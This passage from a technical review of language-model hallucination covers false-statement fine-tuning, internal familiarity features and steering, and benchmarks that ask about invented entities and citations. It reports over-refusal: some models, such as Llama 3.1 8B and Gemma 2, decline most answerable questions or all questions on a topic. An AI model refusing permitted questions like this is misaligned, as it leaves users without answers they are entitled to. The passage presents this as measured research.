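| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on one false statement (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuned on many statements, each shown in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The fine-tuned models became more likely to treat invented things as real, but no more likely to treat real things as invented. Famous fiction was much less affected. Separation for names like Hogwarts fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, presumably because the models had learned that Hogwarts is fictional but nothing about orrenite.

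The model in the last row was trained on far more documents, nearly 500,000 covering about 1,000 statements, yet it lost less. Each document followed a prompt that contained the statement, which may have taught the model to rely on the prompt instead of changing what it generally treats as real. But its training also included true statements and ordinary conversations, and either might have limited the loss.

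None of the three models compared was fine-tuned only on confident documents about a true statement, so the statement's falsehood may not be the cause. Ten thousand confident documents on any obscure subject might make unfamiliar names seem more real. The test also measures the probability of one word, not what a model would write if a user asked about orrenite.

### From small models to large ones

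The singleton bound does not depend on a model's size, and training on more text may not weaken it much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. But the bound matters only for facts that rarely appear in the training text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 store nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, so the bound explains few of their errors there.

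Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. A name often suggests a nationality, and a university suggests a country, so a model can guess some attributes of an unfamiliar person much better than chance. The assumption nearly holds for birthdays but is far from true of occupations.

The invented biographies in Zucchet and colleagues' main experiment are even tidier, since everyone appears equally often, has a unique name and has attributes unrelated to one another. The three phases persisted when the researchers changed the model's size, training settings and basic design. When they made some people more common than others, as in real text, the standstill became shorter. A large model probably learns to recall facts about famous people long before it reads about most obscure ones, so if confident guessing begins when recall does, it should be present for almost all of training.

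The harm from fine-tuning looks smaller under realistic conditions. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers in which new facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak, half the loss in the controlled experiment, and ended only 2.6 points below where it had started. Under their theory, forgetting should be rarer in models that use longer vectors and predict the old facts with more confidence. Large models should therefore forget less, but they tested none above 8 billion weights.

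## How a model judges whether it recognises a name

A model could avoid many guesses by abstaining whenever a user asks about a name it does not recognise. To do that, it needs some internal indication of which names are familiar. Several studies have found activity inside models that indicates whether they recognise a name. This familiarity signal influences whether some chatbots answer or abstain.

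### Features for known and unknown names

The vector that a model computes at each token mixes many pieces of information, and the individual numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind *HalluSAE*, pulls the mixture apart by rebuilding the vector from only a few of its many features:

x ≈ a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + b

Here x is the model's vector, each d is a feature's direction (a fixed list of numbers), each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding x and the number of active features, so most of the a's are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to x.

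Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on base versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then scored every feature at the last token of the name:

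s = f<sub>unknown</sub> − f<sub>known</sub>

Here f is the share of entities in each group that activate the feature. A feature active for 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. To find a general feature, the researchers scored each feature on the four types of entity and chose the one with the highest minimum score. They found a feature for known entities the same way, with the signs reversed.

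The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. The one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, while the one for known entities was active on the real names. Features for unknown entities were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

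The features that the researchers found in the base model also affected the chat version. The smaller chat model normally refused some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the direction for unknown entities made it refuse almost all of them, and also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts, as it did about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model normally declined to answer about.

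These pushes were about twice as long as the vectors they changed, so they show more clearly what the directions can do than what the directions normally do. A better test of their normal role altered the chat model's weights so that no component could write to the direction for unknown entities, and refusals fell sharply. Chat training therefore seems to have reused a signal that pretraining had already produced. The steering effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

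The signal also affects recall. Steering towards "unknown" reduced later heads' attention to the name, especially in the heads that extract its attributes. But the signal had little effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

One weakness of the study is that its labels don't separate recognising a name from knowing facts about the person. A player counts as unknown if the model gets every fact about him wrong, even if it recognises his name.

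### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a case where a model's recognition of a name did not match its knowledge. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for its feed-forward networks out of 30 million features, traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others, and checked the results by changing those features in the real model.

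When the researchers gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". The researchers explain the difference between the two conversations as follows:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question.
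2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which make the "can't answer" features more active.
3. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both of those groups.
4. The features that favour naming a sport then determine the reply.

When the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, nothing suppresses its "can't answer" features. They outweigh the features that favour naming a sport, so the model declines. Declining is the default, which Anthropic called counter-intuitive. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing any sentence, but later training discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute the default to this later training.

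Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". However, activating the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

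They then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them in the Karpathy question eventually made the model decline. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, but recognising it did not give the model the title of a paper he had written.

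The Karpathy answer is a conflation. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as a case where the model did not know the answer, but they did not report testing whether another prompt could elicit one of Karpathy's papers, so the model may have known one and still answered wrongly. Their account also rests on examples selected from the roughly one quarter of prompts they tried for which the tracing method gave satisfying insight.

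### Recognition without reliable facts

Famous people are a useful test of whether the signal tracks names or facts, because a small model may recognise all their names and still have learned few facts about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, ran this test in July 2026 on four Polish chat models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones for each type. Each name appeared in a one-sentence question.

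Brzezinka measured activity at the last token of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer. The measures captured how concentrated the activity was across the units, or neurons, of a feed-forward network. If neuron i has activity a<sub>i</sub>, its share of the total is

p<sub>i</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>² / (a<sub>1</sub>² + a<sub>2</sub>² + …)

Squaring each neuron's share of the activity and adding up the squares measures how concentrated the activity is. If four neurons share all the activity equally, the sum is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and one divided by the sum gives four, the effective number of active neurons. A related measure was the entropy of the shares, which is higher when activity is more spread out. The idea was that activity is concentrated in fewer neurons when a model retrieves a memory than when it makes something up.

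The table gives the results for athletes. Each score in the middle columns is the probability that the better of the two measures correctly ranks a random pair of names, one from each group. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measure would score 1. The last two columns give the number of famous athletes for whom all five of a model's sampled answers were correct.

| Weights | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | All correct, strict marking | All correct, lenient marking |
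|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A trained probe did better still, separating famous from invented athletes with scores of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size. Even the smallest model therefore encoded nearly perfectly which names were famous, although it could seldom describe those athletes without error. For example, it might correctly identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski but add a world championship he never won. Strict marking somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it could fail answers cut short by the length limit. Lenient marking did not penalise those answers for being incomplete, but still counted invented achievements as errors.

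Brzezinka concludes that the signal marks missing entities, not missing facts. Among the famous athletes, neither the concentration measures nor the probe consistently separated those the model described correctly from those it got wrong. The probe scored 0.93 in one test of the largest model but 0.58 in one test of the smallest. With only 42 athletes, such scores vary widely by chance.

Other signals may help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters and that separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73. But their test mixed known and unknown entities, so part of that score may reflect familiarity. Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, did the same in three Bielik models with scores of 0.78 to 0.87. That test also included the obscure and invented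 athletes, which probably made it easier than a test on famous athletes alone.

The Bielik models almost never acted on the signal. They wrote confident biographies of invented athletes and refused only twice in 2,520 answers. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it does not fully explain their rarity, because Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Recognising a name and declining to answer are evidently separate abilities, and a model can have only the first.

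### Degrees of familiarity

Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), tested whether familiarity comes in degrees. He assembled 1,200 real Polish entities, sorted into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. He trained a probe on each of twelve models from four families and compared its scores for the real entities with their popularity. For this he used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

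The correlation was 0.57 for the largest Bielik model, but only 0.11 for Qwen3-14B and 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B, which are similar in size. The training text appears to matter more than size. Two PLLuM models began as general models, and further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in one and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. The probe's scores therefore probably reflect, at least in part, how much a model has read about an entity.

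In Gemma-4-12B, the only model of the four families' largest that ever refused, Brzezinka also steered the signal. He subtracted the average vector for unfamiliar athletes from the average for famous ones to get a direction d of length 1, and added it at layer 30:

h′ = h + α · (‖h‖/√3840) · d

Here h is the model's vector, which has length ‖h‖ and contains 3,840 numbers, and α is the dose. At α = −24, a push away from familiarity, the refusal rate for famous athletes rose from 24% to 100%. At α = 8, the refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and the model fluently wrote biographies instead. Pushes of the same length in random directions garbled the text but never caused refusals.

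Since √3840 is about 62, these doses are about 39% and 13% of the vector's length. They are much smaller than the pushes in the 2024 study, although Brzezinka applied his at every position in the text, while Ferrando and colleagues changed only a few tokens. He also calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. As he acknowledges, the experiment shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse.

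Refusal also seems to involve a later step. Brzezinka found a separate direction at layer 44 that reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes but had no effect for famous ones. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities. A difference that large suggests a learned caution about biographies in addition to any test of familiarity.

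### Familiar things that do not exist

Neither recognising a name nor failing to recognise it settles whether the thing exists.

| | It exists | It does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Robert Lewandowski, the footballer | Bikini Bottom, the cartoon home of SpongeBob SquarePants |
| **Unfamiliar name** | A real athlete in a lower league | "Roman Lewandowicz", an invented athlete |

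The Bielik models were poor at distinguishing obscure athletes from invented ones, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82. Gemma-4-12B refused more often about the obscure athletes than about the invented ones, which is the opposite of the useful pattern.

The scores are above chance, however, and trained probes did better, reaching 0.82 to 0.91 on the same comparison. In Brzezinka's follow-up, probes on the largest model of each family scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating invented names from real ones of all levels of popularity. Part of this may come from how the names are spelled, since a simple classifier that saw only short sequences of letters reached 0.79. The real names in the follow-up also included famous ones, which are easier to separate from invented names.

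Well-known fiction is the opposite case, because its names are familiar but refer to nothing real. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on fictional statements and on synthetic ones, which use newly invented names. One fictional statement places the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and one synthetic statement places the city of Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The researchers estimated familiarity from the probabilities that the models assigned to the words, and the synthetic statements were the least familiar on average.

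The researchers then put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt and asked whether a true statement, such as one placing Surat in India, was true, false or neither. They counted the true statements that the models accepted without the added text but not with it. For cities, the median model rejected or no longer accepted 27% of the true statements it had previously accepted after reading fictional statements, and 51% or 53% after synthetic ones, depending on how the researchers had built the names. For word definitions, the figures were 34% after fictional statements and 49% or 67% after synthetic ones.

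The models therefore responded differently to two sets of equally unreal things, in line with how familiar each set was. But Dies and colleagues measured how stable the models' judgements about real things were, not whether the models knew that Bikini Bottom is fictional. A prompt full of meaningless names might also disrupt a model's answers simply because it is strange.

Sutradhar and Roger's results for Hogwarts suggest that a model can learn that a familiar thing is fictional in the same way it learns other facts. It cannot have learned this about orrenite, a mineral they invented. When their original model labelled invented things like orrenite fictional, it may have done so because they were unfamiliar, so it might also label an obscure real mineral fictional.

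### Whether a transformer can register ignorance

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, cannot detect when it lacks knowledge. They are responding to Kalai and colleagues' proposal that better scoring would encourage models to abstain from answering. They argue that if a model has no internal signal that it lacks knowledge, rewarding it for abstaining cannot teach it when to abstain.

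They start from the premise that a transformer learns how words occur together in text, not which things exist. A low probability for the next token means that the training text offered little precedent for it, either because a fact is rare or because there is no such fact. The model receives the same weak signal in both cases. They conclude that for a transformer, "'I do not know' has no internal correlate." In their view, abstention is just another phrase, which the model produces in contexts like those where it learned the phrase.

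This claim conflicts with the evidence if it is about what is inside these models. Ferrando and colleagues defined known and unknown entities by the model's own answers, found features that tracked the difference across four types of entity, and reduced refusals by removing one of those features. The questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin differ only in the surname, and Claude's training probably didn't include refusals about Michael Batkin. If the question about Batkin resembles earlier ones that Claude learned to decline, the most likely similarity is the unfamiliar name. A model that responds to that unfamiliarity has something inside it that correlates with at least one kind of ignorance.

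A model can use its familiarity with a name as a signal for when to abstain, much as a person might decline to discuss a name they cannot remember hearing. This holds even if familiarity is only a statistical trace of how much text mentioned the name, as Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply. The Polish results suggest that this description of familiarity is largely true.

Their argument is stronger for nonexistence. The familiarity signal does a poor job of distinguishing rare names from invented ones, which is close to the confusion they describe. An internal feature for "I don't know" also doesn't always mean that the model can't answer. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, such a feature became more active when a model role-played a young child, although the model could have answered the question correctly.

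Ackermann and Emanuilov also cite their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks the model's answers against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if an answer fails. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, the program let no false answers through. A database can list which rivers exist, which familiarity cannot do. But the program would catch false answers equally well whether or not the model recognised the names, so its success is not evidence that the model lacks a familiarity signal.

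## What models say about things that do not exist

Questions about things that do not exist make fabrication easy to count. No specific fact about such a thing can be true, so a checker needs no reference answer and only has to decide whether the model abstained. The usual method has three steps:

1. Invent names that look real.
2. Discard any name that occurs in a large collection of text or a database.
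3. Ask a model about the remaining names, and count every answer that describes the thing as a fabrication.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, applied this method to 21 models, using 62,411 invented terms and entities.

### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen invent a term by replacing half of the words in a real one. The replacements are either real words from the same dataset or blends of two such words. For example, blending "enteric" and "macromolecule" gives "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

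Each invented name joins a common pattern to a rarer phrase from the same category. For example, the invented conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" combines "Methods in" with "Intelligent Human", and the invented historical event "Battle for Wagner" combines "Battle for" with "Wagner".

They then search for each name in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and discard any that appears there exactly, in any of four capitalisations. This leaves 36,901 terms, mostly medical, and 25,510 entities, such as festivals, elections and accidents. No category covers people, so the benchmark does not measure invented biographies.

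The basic questions are whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it happened or appeared. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies each answer as an abstention or not. An answer counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt, asks for context or suggests that the user meant something else.

Six openly released models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered the four questions about every name. Their average fabrication rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1% and Mistral 7B at 33.9%. Gemma 2 9B, from the previous Gemma generation, averaged about 17%, so newer models do not necessarily fabricate less.

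### Questions that take existence for granted

When asked whether an invented thing existed, the six models treated it as real in 16.2% of answers. The rate was 33.4% when they were asked what it meant, about 22% when they were asked for a date, and about 29% when they were asked for a place.

The table gives fabrication rates, in percent, for a sample of 1,200 invented entities on which Jung and Gonen tested more models.

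| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low thinking | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

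In separate conversations, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, affirmed the existence of fewer than 5% of the entities but gave a location for 80% of them. Subtracting the first figure from the second shows that it gave a location for at least three quarters of the names without affirming that the entity existed. The same subtraction for the six smaller models, using meanings instead of locations, gives at least 17% of names.

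Models therefore sometimes fabricate details about a name even though they can respond appropriately to the same name under another prompt. This resembles cases where a model knows a fact but still gets it wrong, except that here the model has no fact to recall and only needs to treat the name as unknown. It also fits the Bielik results, in which a familiarity signal was present but rarely led the model to abstain.

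The existence question is easier in one respect, because "no" is an ordinary answer to it. A model that always answered "no" would score perfectly without recognising which names were unfamiliar. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less on questions about dates and places than on the existence question, even though questions about dates and places assume that the thing exists. That assumption therefore can't be the only influence on fabrication. Jung and Gonen suggest that open-ended questions leave more room for a plausible answer. In their sample of terms, questions about etymology, uses and related concepts produced more fabrication than questions about dates and places.

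Instructions can matter more than the question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models 3,000 questions, such as who runs Dalete Systems, a company they had made up. They repeated the test with three sets of instructions and measured how often the models gave a specific answer.

| Model | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Answer only if you know |
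|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Most of these fabrications could evidently have been avoided without changing the weights. But Lu and colleagues compared the instructions only on invented names, so the last column does not show whether the models would still have answered questions about real ones.

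### Thinking, size and specialist training

In PhantomBench, the two models that think before answering, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, fabricated more than most of the others when questions were worded as if a nonexistent thing were real. But these two also differ from the other models in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking.

Varying the amount of thinking within GPT-OSS gives a better test, and more thinking seemed to help. When the model was asked what an invented term meant, its fabrication rate fell from 54.8% at the low thinking setting to 41.0% at the medium one. About a fifth of the medium answers ran out of space, but the rate would still have fallen slightly even if all of those had been fabrications. For places, the model completed only a quarter of its answers about terms at the medium setting, too few for a fair comparison.

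Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen 3 models, the average rate over terms and entities fell from about 21% at 1.7 billion weights to 7% at 14 billion, then rose to 18% at 32 billion. Llama 3's rate rose from about 8% at 8 billion weights to 22% at 70 billion.

Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B fabricated in 47% of its answers, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral did worse than the general Mistral model, at 76% compared with 67%. On invented legal terms, a legal model based on Mistral fabricated in 90% of its answers, compared with 64% for Mistral itself.

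An answer that abstains can still contain a fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers and found false claims about related things in 11 of them. Asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that no such crash appeared to be well documented, but then described a derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017.

### Invented names and rare real ones

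People rarely ask about randomly recombined conference names, so the results matter more if they also indicate how models treat obscure real things. Jung and Gonen tested this with rare concepts, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates across eight models, four questions and two types of concept, for 64 combinations.

Abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare ones (0.755) but only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.322). The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. With common concepts, they more often declined to give a date or place while still treating the concept as real.

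The correlation is good evidence that a model that tends to describe invented things will also tend to answer questions about rare real ones. It doesn't measure how often those answers are wrong, since an answer about a rare concept may be correct. Training a model to decline questions about invented names may also teach it to decline questions about rare real things, if it cannot distinguish the two.

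### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses every question would have a fabrication rate of zero. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs its tests on nonexistent things with questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

The first test uses 8,000 names made by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked against databases. The second uses 1,950 names of businesses, events and products that language models invented, with a web search to confirm that the names were unused. The table's first column averages the results of the two tests, and the other columns cover the Wikipedia questions.

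| Model | Described invented things | Refused answerable questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks cautious when judged only on invented names, but it also refused most questions with known answers. GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly but also described far more invented things. Gemma 2, an extreme case, scored 0% on invented medicines, the best possible score, because it refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

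PhantomBench shows a milder version of the same problem. Most models abstained more often on invented concepts than on common ones, but the three with the lowest fabrication rates also tended to abstain more often than the others on common ones.

The scores also depend on where the names come from. GPT-4o described 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of those that language models had invented. Scores changed with the language model that invented the names, so Bang and colleagues rotated among three models.

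*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for excessive refusal more directly, by taking a factual question about a real entity and changing only the name to that of a fictional entity of the same type. A model that declines to answer both versions is not responding to the difference between the names.

### Why some relations invite invention

A model may invent a landmark's country more readily than a company's chief executive. Lu and colleagues link this to the relation's linearity, which is how well a single calculation can turn the model's vector for any subject into its vector for the answer. The calculation is

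ô = Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector and ô is the predicted vector for the answer. W is a grid of numbers and b a list of numbers, both fitted to real examples of the relation. The researchers then test the calculation on examples they held back, and average this score:

cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)

The vector o represents the correct answer. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the subject's vector has a cosine of 0.1 with o and the prediction has a cosine of 0.9 with o, the score is 0.8.

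In Lu and colleagues' examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62. One rule can approximate the country for many landmarks, but a model has to learn most companies' chief executives one by one. They suggest that the landmark rule still produces a country when the landmark is unknown, which gives the model an easy answer. No such rule works well for an unknown company, so the model is more likely to abstain.

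One model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States, as this account would predict. But models can also invent answers when the relation is less linear. When asked about Dalete Systems, an invented company, a model said its chief executive was Golan Vekstein, who is also made up.

Across 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each, a relation's linearity correlated with its fabrication rate in all four models, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation was also 0.58 in a much larger model with 123 billion weights.

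A simpler explanation is that a country is easier to guess than a chief executive because there are far fewer possible answers. Lu and colleagues controlled for several measures of how varied the correct answers were. Linearity usually remained a significant predictor, but not when they controlled for the effective number of different answers (p = 0.09). With only 15 relations, the data can't cleanly separate the two explanations. The researchers also did not change the linear structure inside a model to see whether this would cause fabrication, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

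For real subjects, wrong answers about highly linear relations were also more often of the right type, such as a real company named as the maker of another company's product. The models were also more accurate on these relations when they answered. Linear structure may therefore help a model both learn real facts and produce believable false ones.

Models can agree with one another about things that one of them invented. In *Shared Imagination*, one model wrote questions about made-up concepts in fields such as physics, and other models were surprisingly good at answering them. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that something exists.

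### Whether the invented things are really nonexistent

A name that doesn't appear in Dolma can still refer to something real, because Dolma's text stops in 2023 and an exact search misses names whose words are in a different order. PhantomBench includes "Ava Tropical depression" as an invented disaster, but a real Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in 2018. A model that describes that storm without pointing out the odd name has misread a garbled reference rather than invented a disaster.

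The best way to check whether a name was in a model's training text is to search that text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) does this for Pythia models, which were trained only on a public collection called The Pile. The median real entity occurred there 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the relation, and the median synthetic one zero to two times, so some synthetic names did occur. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses synthetic names rather than obscure real ones because researchers usually can't establish whether the obscure ones were in a model's training text.

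Personal names are harder still. Lu and colleagues checked their subjects against Wikipedia and Wikidata and flagged only five of 3,000, but one of their synthetic people is called Emily Brown, a name shared by many real people who have no encyclopedia entry. A model should still decline to name her father, because the question does not specify which Emily Brown. If the model answers wrongly, it has made a baseless guess but has not invented a person. *MemoReason* (2026) avoids such cases by excluding ordinary first names and surnames from its fictional names, even in new combinations.

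Other invented terms can be understood from the words they combine. PhantomBench includes "levamisole dermatitis", which joins the name of a drug to the word for inflammation of the skin. A model that gives the literal meaning without a caveat may count as fabricating. Such terms probably account for part of the gap between questions about meaning and questions about existence, but they cannot explain why GPT-OSS supplied so many locations.

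Li and Shi tested fictional entities with NameRank. Fictional people and products had recognition scores of at most 0.02. Fictional papers scored slightly higher, at 0.06, because models could guess their contents well from their descriptive titles.

### Results for newer models

PhantomBench's strongest commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, and the models in HalluLens are older. Newer models do well when the question makes it easy to decline. Li and Shi gave pairs of names to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which name they knew more specific facts about, with "neither" as an option. In 684 pairs of a fictional entity and one the model knew, GPT-5.5 chose the fictional one once, and the other two models never did. When both were fictional, the models answered "neither" 95% to 100% of the time.

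This test is easy because it measures recognition and usually includes a familiar alternative. When Wang and Song asked about one name at a time, the even newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all claimed to know what some synthetic names referred to.

The closest evidence on presupposition comes from petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, a set of 100 questions with nonsensical premises. GPT-5.5 clearly rejected the premise of 34 and partly challenged another 39. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models before the third quarter of 2025 accepted such questions at least half the time, while later Claude models pushed back more than 70% of the time. Arena reports that thinking made most model families outside Anthropic worse at detecting nonsense. But faulty premises are a broader category than invented names, and none of these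 tests measures how a late-2026 model responds when asked for the date or location of something that does not exist.

Most people also use these models with web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that models with search often abstain when asked about invented things, because the search finds no matches. They expect search to help less with rare terms that return a few matches, and not at all where privacy or security rules out searching. In languages with less text online, they expect searches to find too little about real things, which would make models abstain on those too.

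## How invented references are assembled from real parts

The questions in PhantomBench and HalluLens already contained the invented names. When a user asks for references on a topic, the model has to supply the names itself, and the works it invents often consist largely of real authors, journals and titles. A citation to a nonexistent work built from real parts is called a chimeric reference.

References show the mixture of memory and invention more clearly than most text. Their format is so common that a model can reproduce it almost perfectly, with authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages and often a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication online. But most individual papers appear only rarely in training text, so a model can learn what kind of information belongs in each field without learning the correct details for a particular paper. A checker can also look up each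 field separately to see which ones are real.

### A marketing paper that nobody wrote

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which sorts customers by how recently and how often they buy and how much they spend. The model gave a correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist. Niimi traced several parts of the reference to real works.

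| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., and Sikora, J. | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a 2007 paper on product design with Vijay Mahajan. The other two names have no traced source |
| Start of title | "RFM and CLV:" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
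| Rest of title | "Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None found |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Year, volume, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | None found |

The overlap with the 2005 title extends one word past the colon, to "Using". The initials are wrong, because both real authors have first names beginning with R. Their paper and the one by Fader and colleagues both appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, so the model combined parts of two papers from one journal and assigned the result to another. The volume number roughly fits, since the cited journal reached volume 14 in 2013 and, at one volume a year, would have published volume 12 around 2010 or 2011.

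These origins are inferred from resemblance, but they fit the way a model writes, generating each field to be likely given the text so far. The authors' names make one title far more likely than any other if the paper is famous, but that link is weak if the paper is rarely mentioned. The topic's usual authors, phrases and journals can then displace the right ones, much as common pairings did in the overshadowing experiments. Niimi did not test whether another prompt would elicit the real 2005 paper, so the model may never have learned the correct details, or it may have learned them and failed to produce them.

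*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes similar patterns in other models' references. Author lists combine surnames from the right field but match no paper, titles are attributed to real journals and conferences that never published them, and some titles are near-paraphrases of real ones.

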